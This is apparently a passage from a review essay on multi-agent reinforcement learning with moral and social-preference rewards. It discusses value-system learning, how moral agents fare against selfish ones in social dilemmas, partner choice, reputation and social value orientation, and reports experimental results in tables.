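Learning separate weights for everyone requires many answers from each person. The 2025 paper instead sorts people into groups that share a value system. It is the only one of these studies to use data from real people, taken from a survey in which 388 train travellers in Switzerland each chose between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that time, cost and comfort guided these choices. With a single set of weights for everyone, the model matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices and put nearly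 all the weight on comfort. With three groups, it matched 84.5%. About 262 people were in a group that weighted comfort, 88 in one that weighted mainly time, and 38 in one that weighted cost.

The groups seem to reflect real differences, since they correlate with facts that the algorithm never used. Business travellers made up 23% of the time-minded group and 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost-minded group and 8% of the sample. But a person's reason for travelling can change from one journey to the next, so somebody who travels for work on Monday and goes shopping on Saturday might belong in two groups. The cost-minded travellers also had lower incomes and less access to a car, so their choices may reflect a tight budget more than a principle of thrift.

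The weight on comfort may also be unreliable. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where one route was better on one count and worse on the other, they left the model to learn which was more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the single-group model may have fitted its definition of "comfort" to whatever people had chosen. The weight would then partly reflect the gap in the original definition, not just how much people valued comfort.

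Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to sequences of actions and give each group its own policy. Every person compares pairs of trajectories twice, once on each separate value and once overall. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. From an initial set of answers, it makes a first guess at the shared grounding, the groups and their weights.
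2. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's overall answers.
3. It adjusts the grounding and the weights to fit the answers better, giving priority to the grounding.
4. It trains a network that takes any set of weights as input and produces a policy for them.
5. It asks randomly chosen people to compare new trajectories from those policies, and returns to step 2.

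The last step matters because a reward function that fits old comparisons may fail on the behaviour that a newly trained agent produces. The training objective rewards both a good fit to people's answers and what the researchers call conciseness, which is high when even the two most similar groups disagree on many comparisons.

The experiments used 15 simulated firefighters, three for each of five value systems, and 28 simulated car users, two for each of 14 value systems. The values in the car environment are reaching the destination, keeping pedestrians safe and avoiding bumps. One baseline was the 2025 method, which groups people but includes no new questions. The other was an existing algorithm that includes new questions but does not group people, so the researchers sorted them into groups afterwards. The table gives averages over ten runs, on comparisons held back from training. The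 worst-case loss is how much the worst-served value system loses by using the groups' policies instead of a reference set of policies trained on the true rewards.

| Environment | Method | Overall answers predicted | Single-value answers predicted | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Groups, no new questions | 91.5% | 85.9% | 46.7 |
| Firefighters | New questions, no groups | 92.2% | 89.2% | 1.2 |
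| Firefighters | Both | 96.8% | 95.9% | 0.2 |
| Car | Groups, no new questions | 77.1% | 69.5% | 18.6 |
| Car | New questions, no groups | 89.0% | 76.1% | 1.8 |
| Car | Both | 90.8% | 83.9% | 1.5 |

The largest gain came from asking new questions. Without them, the model still predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' answers, but the policies trained on its rewards were useless. Adding groups clearly helped with the firefighters, but with the car it mainly improved the grounding and changed the worst-case loss by less than the variation between runs.

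The new questions are also the main obstacle to using the method with people, because there are so many of them. By the settings in the paper's supplement, each simulated firefighter compares about 88,000 pairs of trajectories, whereas the train travellers answered nine questions each. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list fewer questions among the requirements for real use. The questions are still far more realistic than the rival algorithm's, since people answer only about their own values and not as if they held arbitrary weights.

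### How grouping can erase a minority

The measure of fit is an average over people, so a model can score well while fitting a small group badly. If one set of weights predicts 90% of the answers of 97 people and only half the answers of the other three, the average is still 88.8%. Similarly, when the model allowed only one value system for the train travellers, the 38 people who cared mostly about cost, a tenth of the sample, were assigned an agent that gave cost almost no weight. Even with three groups, the model fit the comfort-minded majority best, at 86.5%, compared with about 80% and 82% for the smaller groups.

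The preference for clearly distinct groups adds to the pressure to merge them. In the 2026 algorithm, if two groups' weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value, everyone in the smaller group moves to the larger one. This removes duplicates, but a small difference in weights can decide a close choice. People with speed weights of 0.48 and 0.52 choose differently in the second pair of the route example, yet the rule would merge them. In the car environment, the algorithm found between four and six groups for 14 value systems. Some of that grouping is harmless, because different weights can lead to the same policy. A designer can't tell which cases are harmless from the average fit, and would need to check separately the people whose group fits them worst.

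Allowing more groups improved the fit to the train data, but the groups became less distinct and each had fewer members to learn from. Giving a minority its own group also guarantees it a policy of its own, but doesn't settle how several groups reach one shared decision, which a later section covers.

### Values that a person will not trade

Chloe chose the safe route every time. She may give speed a small weight, or she may refuse to give up any safety for speed but still prefer the faster of two equally safe routes. The second possibility is a lexicographic order with safety first, which a weighted sum cannot express in general. If speed had a weight of zero, the agent would be indifferent between two equally safe routes. If it had a weight of 0.01, 100 points of speed would outweigh one point of safety.

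A small enough weight still works on a fixed map with limited speeds, but it may fail when the agent faces an offer outside the range that the questions covered. Weighted sums can also misrepresent people at the other extreme, who prefer a balanced compromise to satisfying either value fully, as in Chaput's example of three actions.

The train data suggest that such limits matter in practice. A neural network of the same size, trained without separate values and treating all the travellers as one person, matched 96.4% of their choices, compared with 84.5% for the model with three groups. Part of the gap may come from a flexible network fitting noise, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values. The network was more accurate but no longer explained the choices, because its scores did not correspond to time, cost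 or comfort.

In their 2026 paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose a compromise in which the weights change under stated conditions, such as more weight on sustainability in densely populated areas. The weights would stay readable, and near a school all the weight could go to safety. But the agent still could not tell whether Chloe's refusal is absolute, because some very small weight on speed would fit any finite list of her answers as well as zero weight does, so somebody has to ask her directly.

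## Pairs and populations of agents with different moral rewards

An agent that knows its owner's values exactly still has to act alongside agents with other values, and how well it does depends on them as much as on its own reward. In 2023 Tennant and colleagues studied this in pairs of agents. They let six types learn against one another in every combination: selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality and kind agents, and a mixed agent that gave equality and kindness equal weight. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times from different random starts, recording how both agents behaved at the end.

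### Pairs in three games

A selfish player may defect in a social dilemma out of greed, hoping to gain more from a partner who cooperates, or out of fear of cooperating with a partner who defects. The prisoner's dilemma involves both motives. Tennant and colleagues added one game that involves only greed and another that involves only fear.

In the volunteer's dilemma, also known as chicken, both players get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 2. Greed is a reason to defect here but fear is not, because a player whose partner defects still gets more by cooperating (2) than by defecting (1). In the stag hunt, two players who cooperate catch a stag and get 5 each. If only one defects, by hunting a hare instead, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 1. If both defect, they get 2 each. A player gains nothing by defecting against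 a cooperator, so fear is the only reason to defect.

By the end of training, the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents cooperated with every learning partner in all three games. The table lists these four types as steady cooperators and gives the share of runs that ended in each outcome.

| Pairing | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steady cooperators | both cooperate 100% | both cooperate 100% | both cooperate 100% |
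| Selfish and steady cooperator | selfish agent exploits 100% | selfish agent exploits about 56%, both cooperate over 40% | selfish agent exploits up to 43%, both cooperate over 55% |
| Selfish and equality | both defect 100% | both cooperate 34% | both cooperate 45%, both defect 42% |
| Two selfish | both defect 100% | both cooperate 21%, both defect at most 25% | both defect 36% |
| Two equality | both defect 50% | both defect 40% | both defect 48% |

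The results are clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, where the selfish agent always defects. The steady cooperators keep cooperating with it because their moral rewards give them no reason to stop. Only the equality agent stops cooperating with a defector, which leaves the selfish agent with 2 points a round instead of 4. But the equality agent does worse when it plays another equality agent, because mutual defection satisfies both. Because it learned slowly, it also exploited steady cooperators in some runs, so the equality reward produced less equality between the two players than the other moral rewards did.

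The selfish agent's results in the other two games are harder to interpret because it often failed to play its best response. In the stag hunt, it gets 5 points by cooperating with a steady cooperator and 4 by defecting, yet it defected in up to 43% of runs. In the volunteer's dilemma, it would gain a point by defecting, yet it cooperated in over 40%. A likely explanation is that both agents move at random at the start of training. Against a random partner, cooperating and defecting both earn 3 points on average in these two games, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma defecting earns 3 and cooperating 2. The selfish agent therefore learns nothing early on about which move is better, and by the time its partner behaves consistently, it is exploring much less. If this is right, these percentages partly reflect when training stopped, and they are weaker evidence than the prisoner's dilemma results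 about what the rewards lead to.

An exploited agent in these experiments cannot leave its partner. Tennant and colleagues suggested, as a next step, letting agents choose their partners. They expected utilitarian agents to do well, because these agents earn more with cooperative partners, and found equality agents harder to predict. They made no prediction about the deontological agent, whose results turned out to be surprising.

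### Sixteen agents that choose their partners

Partner choice can produce cooperation even when no agent has a moral reward. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained purely selfish agents on the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saw every other agent's last move and chose a partner, which could not refuse. With random pairing instead, all the agents learned to defect.

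With partner choice, the agents also began by defecting. They then learned to pick partners who had just cooperated, and exploited them. This gave cooperators more games than defectors, and so more chances to earn points. Some agents began to copy their partner's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat, and exploitation was no longer advantageous. By around episode 10,000, about 90% of the agents picked as partners had cooperated in their last game, and after 15,000 episodes most games ended in mutual cooperation.

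*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* applies a similar design to agents with different morals. It uses nine populations, each with a different majority type from the earlier table of rewards. Each population has 16 agents, eight of the majority type and one of each of the other eight types. Every run lasts 30,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

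In each episode, every agent looks at the last moves of the other 15 and picks a partner, so there are 16 games. Before a game, each player sees only the other's last move. An agent has two neural networks, one for picking partners and one for playing. Both learn from the agent's own reward, so a kind agent picks partners by how much kindness reward they bring. Throughout training, 10% of partner choices and 5% of game moves are random.

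Cooperation was highest, at around 70%, in the populations with a utilitarian or a kind majority. The majority-utilitarian population took longer to reach that level, staying at about 60% for the first 10,000 episodes. The majority-kind population cooperated a lot early on, fell to about 60% around episode 9,000 and then recovered. The population with a deontological majority settled at 60%. Populations with an equality or an inequality majority cooperated less, and the majority-anti-utilitarian population cooperated least.

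Most of the 70% figure follows from which agents were in the population, rather than from moral agents getting others to cooperate. In each of the two most cooperative populations, ten of the 16 agents (62.5%) were utilitarian, deontological or kind, and these types learn to cooperate with anybody. The deontological population also had ten such agents but cooperated less, which suggests a problem with how its agents met.

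### What the majority does to a selfish agent

A selfish agent is a useful test of moral influence because its own reward gives it no moral reason to cooperate. In most of the populations it defected almost all the time. With a utilitarian majority it cooperated more at first, but its cooperation rate dropped to 10% in the second half of training. With an equality majority it cooperated close to 40% of the time, by far the most of any population.

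The equality agents in that population also cooperated about 40% of the time, and the study suggests that this drove the selfish agent to do the same. Their reward could explain how, because an equality agent earns the most by matching its partner's move. If agents tend to repeat themselves, the best guess at a partner's next move is its last one, so the equality agent should copy that move, which is tit-for-tat. A selfish agent can then gain by cooperating. Utilitarian and kind agents cooperate whatever the selfish agent does, so they give it little reason to stop defecting.

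This would also explain why selfish agents learned to cooperate in the all-selfish populations of Anastassacos and colleagues but kept defecting in the mixed population with a selfish majority. In an all-selfish population, the victims eventually learn to retaliate, which ends the exploitation. The mixed population always contains a utilitarian, a deontological and a kind agent that keep cooperating with defectors. Many of the other types also picked the selfish agents about as often as they picked anyone else, despite the defection. The two studies differ in the number of agents and the details of training as well, so the mix of types may not be the whole explanation.

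In the population with an equality majority, equal outcomes came as much from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation, and the average equality score stayed below 0.7 out of 1. However, the worse-off player in each game did relatively well there. This player also did well with a utilitarian or kind majority, getting about 1.5 points on average, compared with between 0.5 and 1 in all the other populations.

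Prosocial agents generally collected fewer game points over the whole run than selfish and antisocial ones, because others exploited them and they did not exploit anyone. Deontological agents collected the fewest. The anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents did especially well when most of the population was deontological. These totals depend partly on how often an agent plays. For example, a defector picked by all eight deontological agents in one episode would play eight extra games and collect 32 points from them.

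### Why rule-followers choose defectors

One would expect eight agents that all cooperate with cooperators to seek each other out and earn 3 points each per game. Instead, the deontological agents mostly picked the anti-utilitarian and the aggressive agent, which defected against them every time. The study explains this as the safest way to avoid breaking their rule. The steps can be worked out from the reward and the training settings:

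1. The agent loses 5 each time it breaks its rule and can never earn more than 0.
2. A cooperative partner is a risk. Because 5% of the agent's moves are random and half of those are defections, it breaks the rule in 2.5% of such games even once it has learned the rule perfectly. That costs it 0.125 per game on average, and early in training it costs much more.
3. A partner that has just defected is no risk at all, because no move against it breaks the rule.
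4. The network that picks partners learns from the same reward, so it comes to prefer recent defectors. The agents that defect all the time are the most dependable choice.
5. In the game that follows, the deontological agent cooperates and the partner defects. The agent gets 0 points and the partner gets 4.
6. The agent's game points are not part of its reward, so nothing tells it that the choice was a bad one.

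The agent does very well by its own measure, like a person who never breaks a promise because they only deal with people they have promised nothing.

The fifth step needs further explanation because the rule does not require cooperation with a defector. In the 2023 tests, deontological agents often defected against a program that always defected, but in the 2024 populations they learned to cooperate almost always. The difference may come from how the agents store what they learn. In 2023 they kept a table with a separate Q-value for every situation and move, while in 2024 one neural network computed all the Q-values. Penalties for defecting against cooperators could therefore also have lowered the network's estimate for defecting against defectors. If so, the exploitation depends on how the agents store what they learn as well as on the moral rule.

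If the agents did retaliate, the exploiters would get 1 point instead of 4. But the rule-followers would still pick them, because defectors would still be the safest partners, and eight agents willing to cooperate would spend their time in mutual defection. The choice of partner is therefore the deeper problem, and random pairing would serve these agents better. Only three of a deontological agent's 15 possible partners in this population (the selfish, anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents) defect nearly all the time, so it would meet one of them in about a fifth of its games.

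One remedy is to include game points in the agent's reward. An agent that follows its rule gets 3 points with a partner that cooperates and at most 1 with a partner that defects. The difference of at least 2 points is far larger than the 0.125 it loses through occasional mistakes. Even if the designer gave game points a tenth of their full weight, the difference would be at least 0.2, which is still enough to make cooperators the better partners. Tennant and colleagues plan to combine moral and self-interested rewards in further work.

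Another remedy is to select partners by a fixed rule instead of by the moral reward. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) models one such rule, out-for-tat, in which an agent stays with its partner only if both have just cooperated, and otherwise draws a new one at random. Under this rule, a partner that has stayed is likely to be more cooperative than a new one. A deontological agent that followed it would leave an exploiter after one round and keep a cooperative partner until one of them defected.

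### How far the finding reaches

The population study covers only the prisoner's dilemma, and the pair experiments show that changing the game can matter a lot. Deontological agents' preference for defectors should still carry over to other games, because their reward depends only on the players' moves, not on the payoffs. The resulting harm, however, depends on both the payoffs and the presence of committed defectors to choose. Every population in the study contained at least one anti-utilitarian and one aggressive agent. Without them, a deontological agent could only look for partners that had defected by chance or as part of a changing strategy.

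Agents could see only one past move, so a defector could cooperate once to attract a partner and then exploit it. The malicious deontological agent, which earns its reward by defecting against cooperators, did not always defect, and the study attributes this to the advantage of looking cooperative when others choose partners. The short record can also harm agents that retaliate. In the all-selfish populations of Anastassacos and colleagues, an agent that punished a defector looked like a defector itself in the next round, and others became less likely to pick it. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem, and at one stage they earned the most, protected by other agents' retaliation.

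The agents' types were also fixed, so the results show how the types affect each other but not which of them would last. If owners could replace low-earning agents with more profitable types, they would probably replace the deontological agents first, and the defectors would then lose their best source of points.

Agents in the 2024 populations did not punish exploiters. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested the effect of adding punishment. They used populations of five selfish agents that played the prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. After each round, an agent could give up 10 points to take 3 from its partner, from a player in another game, or from either, depending on the experiment. An agent that punished a defector got points back. When it got back 7, a net loss of 3, the agents did not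 learn to punish and no population learned to cooperate, even with partner choice and public reputations. When it got back 12, a net gain of 2, every kind of population learned to cooperate.

Punishment therefore worked only when agents were rewarded for punishing, and only because the environment defined in advance which punishments were just. Agents that punished their own partners also widely punished cooperators until about episode 140. A group of deontological agents would not punish, because their reward includes nothing for it. Adding punishment to the mixed population would mean relying on the other types to punish or changing the deontological agents' reward.

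### Whether reputation would help

Reputation could make matters worse with the deontological agents, although it seems a natural remedy because it gives agents more information than a partner's last move. These agents don't pick defectors by mistake, so an accurate record of who defects would help them find defectors more reliably.

Reputation could still help if it changed what agents gain from cooperating with a defector, as it does under some social norms. Under one such norm, stern judging, an agent earns a good reputation by cooperating with agents in good standing and defecting against those in bad standing. The deontological agents would earn a bad reputation for cooperating with known exploiters, and an agent that retaliates would not be mistaken for an exploiter.

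It is less clear that agents can learn to use such a norm. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten selfish agents stern judging as a ready-made norm and paired them at random. In their game, a player who cooperates gives up some reward to benefit its partner. When the partner gained five times what the cooperator lost, evolutionary models predicted about 70% cooperation, but the learning agents did hardly better with stern judging than with a norm known to be ineffective. Even when the gain was ten times the loss, cooperation reached only 40%. Cooperation stayed low because universal defection remains an equilibrium. If everybody ignores reputations, no agent gains by maintaining a good one. Cooperation became stable when the researchers both included some agents with fixed, cooperative strategies and added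 a reward for how well an agent's strategy would do against a copy of itself.

More recent methods let agents learn what a reputation should mean. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced COOPER, in which each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. It updates the scores using those shared by its neighbours in a social network and its own last two encounters with a partner. It learns how to set and use the scores entirely from its game reward. The main test is a donation game, in which one player can give up 0.3 of its reward to give the other 0.5. Ten COOPER agents on a network with a few well-connected members cooperated 72.6% of the time, while agents without the method ended up defecting.

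Song and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on exploitation. They placed a single COOPER agent among nine agents with fixed strategies: two that always cooperated, two that defected unless their partner had a good reputation, and five that played a version of tit-for-tat. The COOPER agent cooperated steadily with the conditional defectors and the tit-for-tat players, because their cooperation depended on its reputation. It cooperated slightly less with the two unconditional cooperators, because they would cooperate regardless. It did not defect against them all the time, because the other agents would have learned of it and its reputation with them would have suffered.

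This suggests that reputation can limit exploitation without ending it. An agent that cooperates unconditionally is safe only to the extent that other agents respond to how its partners treat it. Reputation would not deter the aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents of the 2024 study, because their rewards favour defection whatever their reputation. COOPER agents are paired at random, so the experiments do not show what happens when a rule-follower seeks out partners with a bad reputation.

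Reputation was also fragile in these experiments. When agents could manipulate the scores they passed on, cooperation fell from 72.6% to 47%. With the same amount of training, it fell to 39.8% in groups of 30 and 33.6% in groups of 60, perhaps because information takes longer to spread through a larger network. When all agents started with a perfect score instead of a neutral one, cooperation reached only 38%.

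The learned scores also did not always correspond to moral approval. When all ten agents could share scores directly, cooperating lowered an agent's score and defecting raised it. In a worked example from the paper, two agents with this norm both cooperate in one round, both defect in the next, and keep alternating. Neither gains by departing from this pattern, but they get only half of what they would get by always cooperating.

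*Emergence of cooperation* (2026) uses reputation differently, to set how much weight a learner gives to different sources of information. It finds that reputation promotes cooperation by changing how agents take in social information, without rewarding cooperative acts directly. This could affect a selfish agent, which benefits from learning what works for others. A deontological agent already earns its moral reward, so it would need a different reward or a different way of meeting partners.

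### Diversity that has nothing to do with values

The results for mixed populations suggest that moral diversity can sometimes make selfish agents more cooperative. Some other differences between agents have a similar effect, including how fast they learn. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, learning speed determined whether selfish agents ended in defection or in generous tit-for-tat. How learning speed has this effect matters for interpreting the moral experiments.

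Each of the 2,500 agents in that study has two numbers. Its reciprocity, p, is the chance that it cooperates after its partner has cooperated, and its forgiveness, q, is the chance that it cooperates after its partner has defected. Cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. Suppose an agent cooperates one more time. It pays c, and its partner becomes more likely to cooperate in return by p − q, using the partner's own numbers. The extra act therefore pays only if

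b · (p − q) > c

In the main simulations, b is 1 and c is 0.5, so cooperating yields a higher payoff than defecting only against partners whose reciprocity exceeds their forgiveness by more than 0.5.

The agents start with random values of p and q. On average the two are equal, so cooperation brings no advantage and everyone begins to move towards defection. Fast learners quickly lose both reciprocity and forgiveness. Slow learners hardly change at first, and by the time they do, most of the others are defecting. Against partners that nearly always defect, an agent loses a lot by forgiving but almost nothing by being willing to return cooperation, because they rarely cooperate. The slow learners therefore lose their forgiveness and keep their reciprocity, which makes them tit-for-tat players. Once there are enough of them, cooperation becomes advantageous again and the fast learners return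 to it. The population ends up returning every act of cooperation and forgiving about half of all defections.

A further test confirmed that the slow learners matter early on. After forgiveness had collapsed, the researchers changed the learning rates. A population that had started with varied rates still reached cooperation when every agent was given the same low rate, while one that had started with equal rates still ended in defection when given varied ones. Varied rates also helped cooperation recover when the researchers pushed some agents away from generous tit-for-tat. In 500 simulations for each kind of population, full reciprocity always returned when rates varied and never when they were equal.

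Adding a little random noise to the agents' learning also led a population with equal learning rates to cooperation, although two noisy learners on their own still ended in defection. With 1,000 agents the outcome was nearly the same every time, but with ten agents, close to the 16 in the moral populations, it varied from run to run under many of the settings.

These agents adjust their strategies directly, whereas those of Tennant and colleagues estimate Q-values, so the result may not carry over. Still, it raises the question of why the equality majority was the only group that got a selfish agent to cooperate for long. Equality agents are rewarded for equal outcomes, and the selfish agent may have responded to their tit-for-tat-like behaviour. They are also slow to settle, as the pair experiments showed, which may have kept cooperation going long enough for the selfish agent to learn.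 Repeating the experiment with faster learning for the equality agents, and with slower learning for some of the selfish ones, would help to separate these explanations.

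## Agents that differ in how much they care about others' rewards

The utilitarian agent of Tennant and colleagues counts its partner's points as much as its own, and the selfish agent does not count them at all. Many positions lie in between. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide reward between themselves and others. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) builds this preference into the reward of learning agents, so that their values can differ by degree.

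### An angle between own and others' reward

Suppose a graph shows an agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the average reward of all the other agents on the vertical axis. Each outcome is a point on this graph, and the line from the origin to that point has an angle:

θ = arctan (others' average reward / own reward)

At 0° the others get nothing, at 45° everyone does equally well, and at 90° the agent itself gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle θ*, which is its social value orientation, and learns from

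U = r − w · |θ* − θ|

where r is its game reward and w sets how much the target matters. The table applies this to the 2023 version of the prisoner's dilemma, with angles in radians and w set to 2 for illustration.

| Outcome | Own and partner's points | Angle | Selfish agent (target 0°) | Prosocial agent (target 45°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 45° | 1.43 | 3.00 |
| Only the partner defects | 1, 4 | 76° | −1.65 | −0.08 |
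| Only the agent defects | 4, 1 | 14° | 3.51 | 2.92 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 45° | 0.43 | 2.00 |

The selfish agent should always defect. The prosocial agent should cooperate with a cooperator (3.00, against 2.92 for defecting) and defect against a defector, so the game between two prosocial agents becomes a stag hunt. If the weight w were below about 1.85, the prosocial agent would always defect too.

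The labels are slightly misleading. An agent with a target of 0° loses reward whenever its partner earns anything, so it is not simply indifferent to others. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a simpler formula without this feature:

U = r · cos θ* + r̄ · sin θ*

Here r̄ is the others' average reward. At 0° the agent learns only from its own reward. At 45° with two players, it learns from 0.71 times the sum of both rewards, so it is a utilitarian and cooperates even with a defector. Agents described as "prosocial agents at 45°" in two different studies can therefore respond to exploitation in opposite ways.

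### Envy and guilt

Inequity aversion is a related idea from behavioural economics. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it to learning agents. For an agent i in a group of N,

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where each sum runs over the other agents j. The α term, informally called envy, lowers an agent's reward when others are ahead of it. The β term, called guilt, lowers it when the agent is ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that exploits a cooperator receives 4 − 3β, so guilt makes cooperation the better reply once β exceeds one third. An exploited cooperator receives 1 − 3α, so envy gives it one more reason to defect.

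In longer games, two agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so comparing their rewards moment by moment would be meaningless. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which rewards count for less as they get older, and McKee and colleagues adopted the same method to compute their angles.

### Two ways to ruin an orchard

Both studies use small video games in which five agents move around a grid, see only a 15-by-15 window and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. An agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

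In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only while a river some distance away is fairly clean. Waste keeps accumulating in the river, and each episode starts with so much of it that no apples grow. Some agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river, which earns no reward, while the others can stay and eat apples.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. In the version Hughes and colleagues used, an empty spot has a 5% chance of regrowing an apple at each step if three or more apples are close by, a 0.5% chance if one is, and no chance if none are. Every agent gains by picking quickly, but together they can strip the orchard permanently. HarvestPatch, the variant in the 2020 study, divides the apples into separate patches, and a patch never grows back once an agent takes its last apple.

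Different preferences help in Cleanup and Harvest because Cleanup requires some of the agents to work, while Harvest requires nearly all of them to show restraint. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with guilt did much better than groups without it, and two of the five did most of the cleaning. Envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples because it fined the agents that overharvested, though the group lost a large part of its reward to the fines. Guilt was also easy to exploit, and Hughes and colleagues found that it worked only when most of the group had it.

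*OpenSocialJax* (2026) found a similar contrast without any reward formula, by having five different language models control one agent each. In a game with a river to clean, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning although it had noticed that another agent never did, and the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In a game that called for restraint, the mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as the teams of less restrained models. One agent can clean the river for everybody, even if that leaves it worse off, but its restraint doesn't stop the other four from eating the apples it leaves.

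### Mixed populations against uniform ones

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, in which every agent had the same target (0°, 45° or 90°), and 80 mixed ones. The mixed populations had average targets from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. The table shows how much reward each kind of population collected and how equally its members shared it, on a scale from 0 (one agent got everything) to 1 (equal shares).

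| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
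| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists, at 90°, collected the most in HarvestPatch but shared it very unequally. The cause is a version of the lazy-agent problem, in which an agent learning from a shared reward stops contributing because it can earn the reward from others' work. Each altruist aimed for the others to have everything, which they could not all achieve because somebody had to eat the apples. Most did the public work and earned almost nothing from the game, while a few collected the apples. The agents that did the public work kept doing it whichever group they were in.

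Mixed populations also divide the work, but differences in the agents' targets help determine who does what. In one mixed Cleanup population with an average target of 75°, an agent with a target ten degrees higher removed about 17 more units of pollution per episode. Agents with higher targets also went to the river while there were still apples to pick. In HarvestPatch, they left the last apple in a patch unpicked more often and kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvesting over more patches.

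McKee and colleagues combined efficiency and equality in one number by using the median return, which is what the middle agent of a population earns. In HarvestPatch, it was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. They concluded that diversity produces more general and better-performing policies.

### The mixture or the average

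These medians pool populations with very different average targets. A third of the uniform populations were selfish and a third were extreme altruists, while no mixed population had an average at either end. The two kinds share only one average, 45°. At that average, the mixed populations collected 764 in HarvestPatch and the uniform ones 666, a difference much smaller than the standard deviation among the mixed populations (236). In Cleanup, both collected almost nothing.

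Mixed populations with an average target of 75° collected 1,939 in Cleanup, more than three times the uniform altruists' total, but there was no uniform population at 75° for comparison. Such a population might also have avoided the altruists' split, because a target of 75° leaves an agent some reason to eat, while a target of 90° leaves none. The mixed populations at this average were also not very diverse, since nearly all their members had targets well above 45°.

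Comparing the mixed populations with each other gives better evidence about diversity itself. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of targets went with a somewhat higher median return when the average target was high (p = 0.03). In Cleanup, the study found no reliable effect (p = 0.30). The researchers chose the weight w that worked best for uniform altruists, which strengthens the case for diversity because the settings did not favour the mixed populations. Overall, the study shows that caring a lot about others helps in both games, but only suggests that variation in how much agents care helps further.

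### Playing with strangers

A good median return among familiar agents does not show how an agent would do among new ones, so the claim about general policies also needs to be tested with unfamiliar partners. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) tested agents with partners from other populations. They measured diversity as the chance that two agents from a population choose different actions in the same situation. Mixed orientations raised this measure in HarvestPatch, but uniform orientations did not.

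To test agents with new partners, the researchers instead varied diversity by changing the population size, from one agent to eight. Larger populations behaved more diversely in all four games. In HarvestPatch and a traffic game, however, agents from the largest populations earned no more in new groups than agents trained only with copies of themselves. Diversity did help in a cooking game with a shared goal and in a team contest, where an agent's own interest does not conflict with its team's.

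Madhushani and colleagues tested mixed orientations directly. They also questioned how diversity is measured, since two agents can choose different actions and still end up in the same place. They call diversity meaningful when it affects the course of the game. In three of their games, two players gather green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When the players meet, the mix each has gathered determines their payoffs. Agents in these games are diverse if they gather different mixes. In a fourth game, five players eat mushrooms that benefit the eater, everyone, only the others, or nobody, and agents are diverse if they eat different mixes of mushrooms.

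Four selfish agents gathered nearly the same mix as each other, while agents with targets of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° gathered different mixes. A negative target rewards an agent for lowering the others' reward. The researchers then trained a new, selfish agent alongside each kind of population and tested it with unfamiliar partners, such as tit-for-tat players. The scores run from 0 for the worst agent tested to 1 for the best, averaged over the partners.

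| Game | Trained with mixed orientations | Trained with selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

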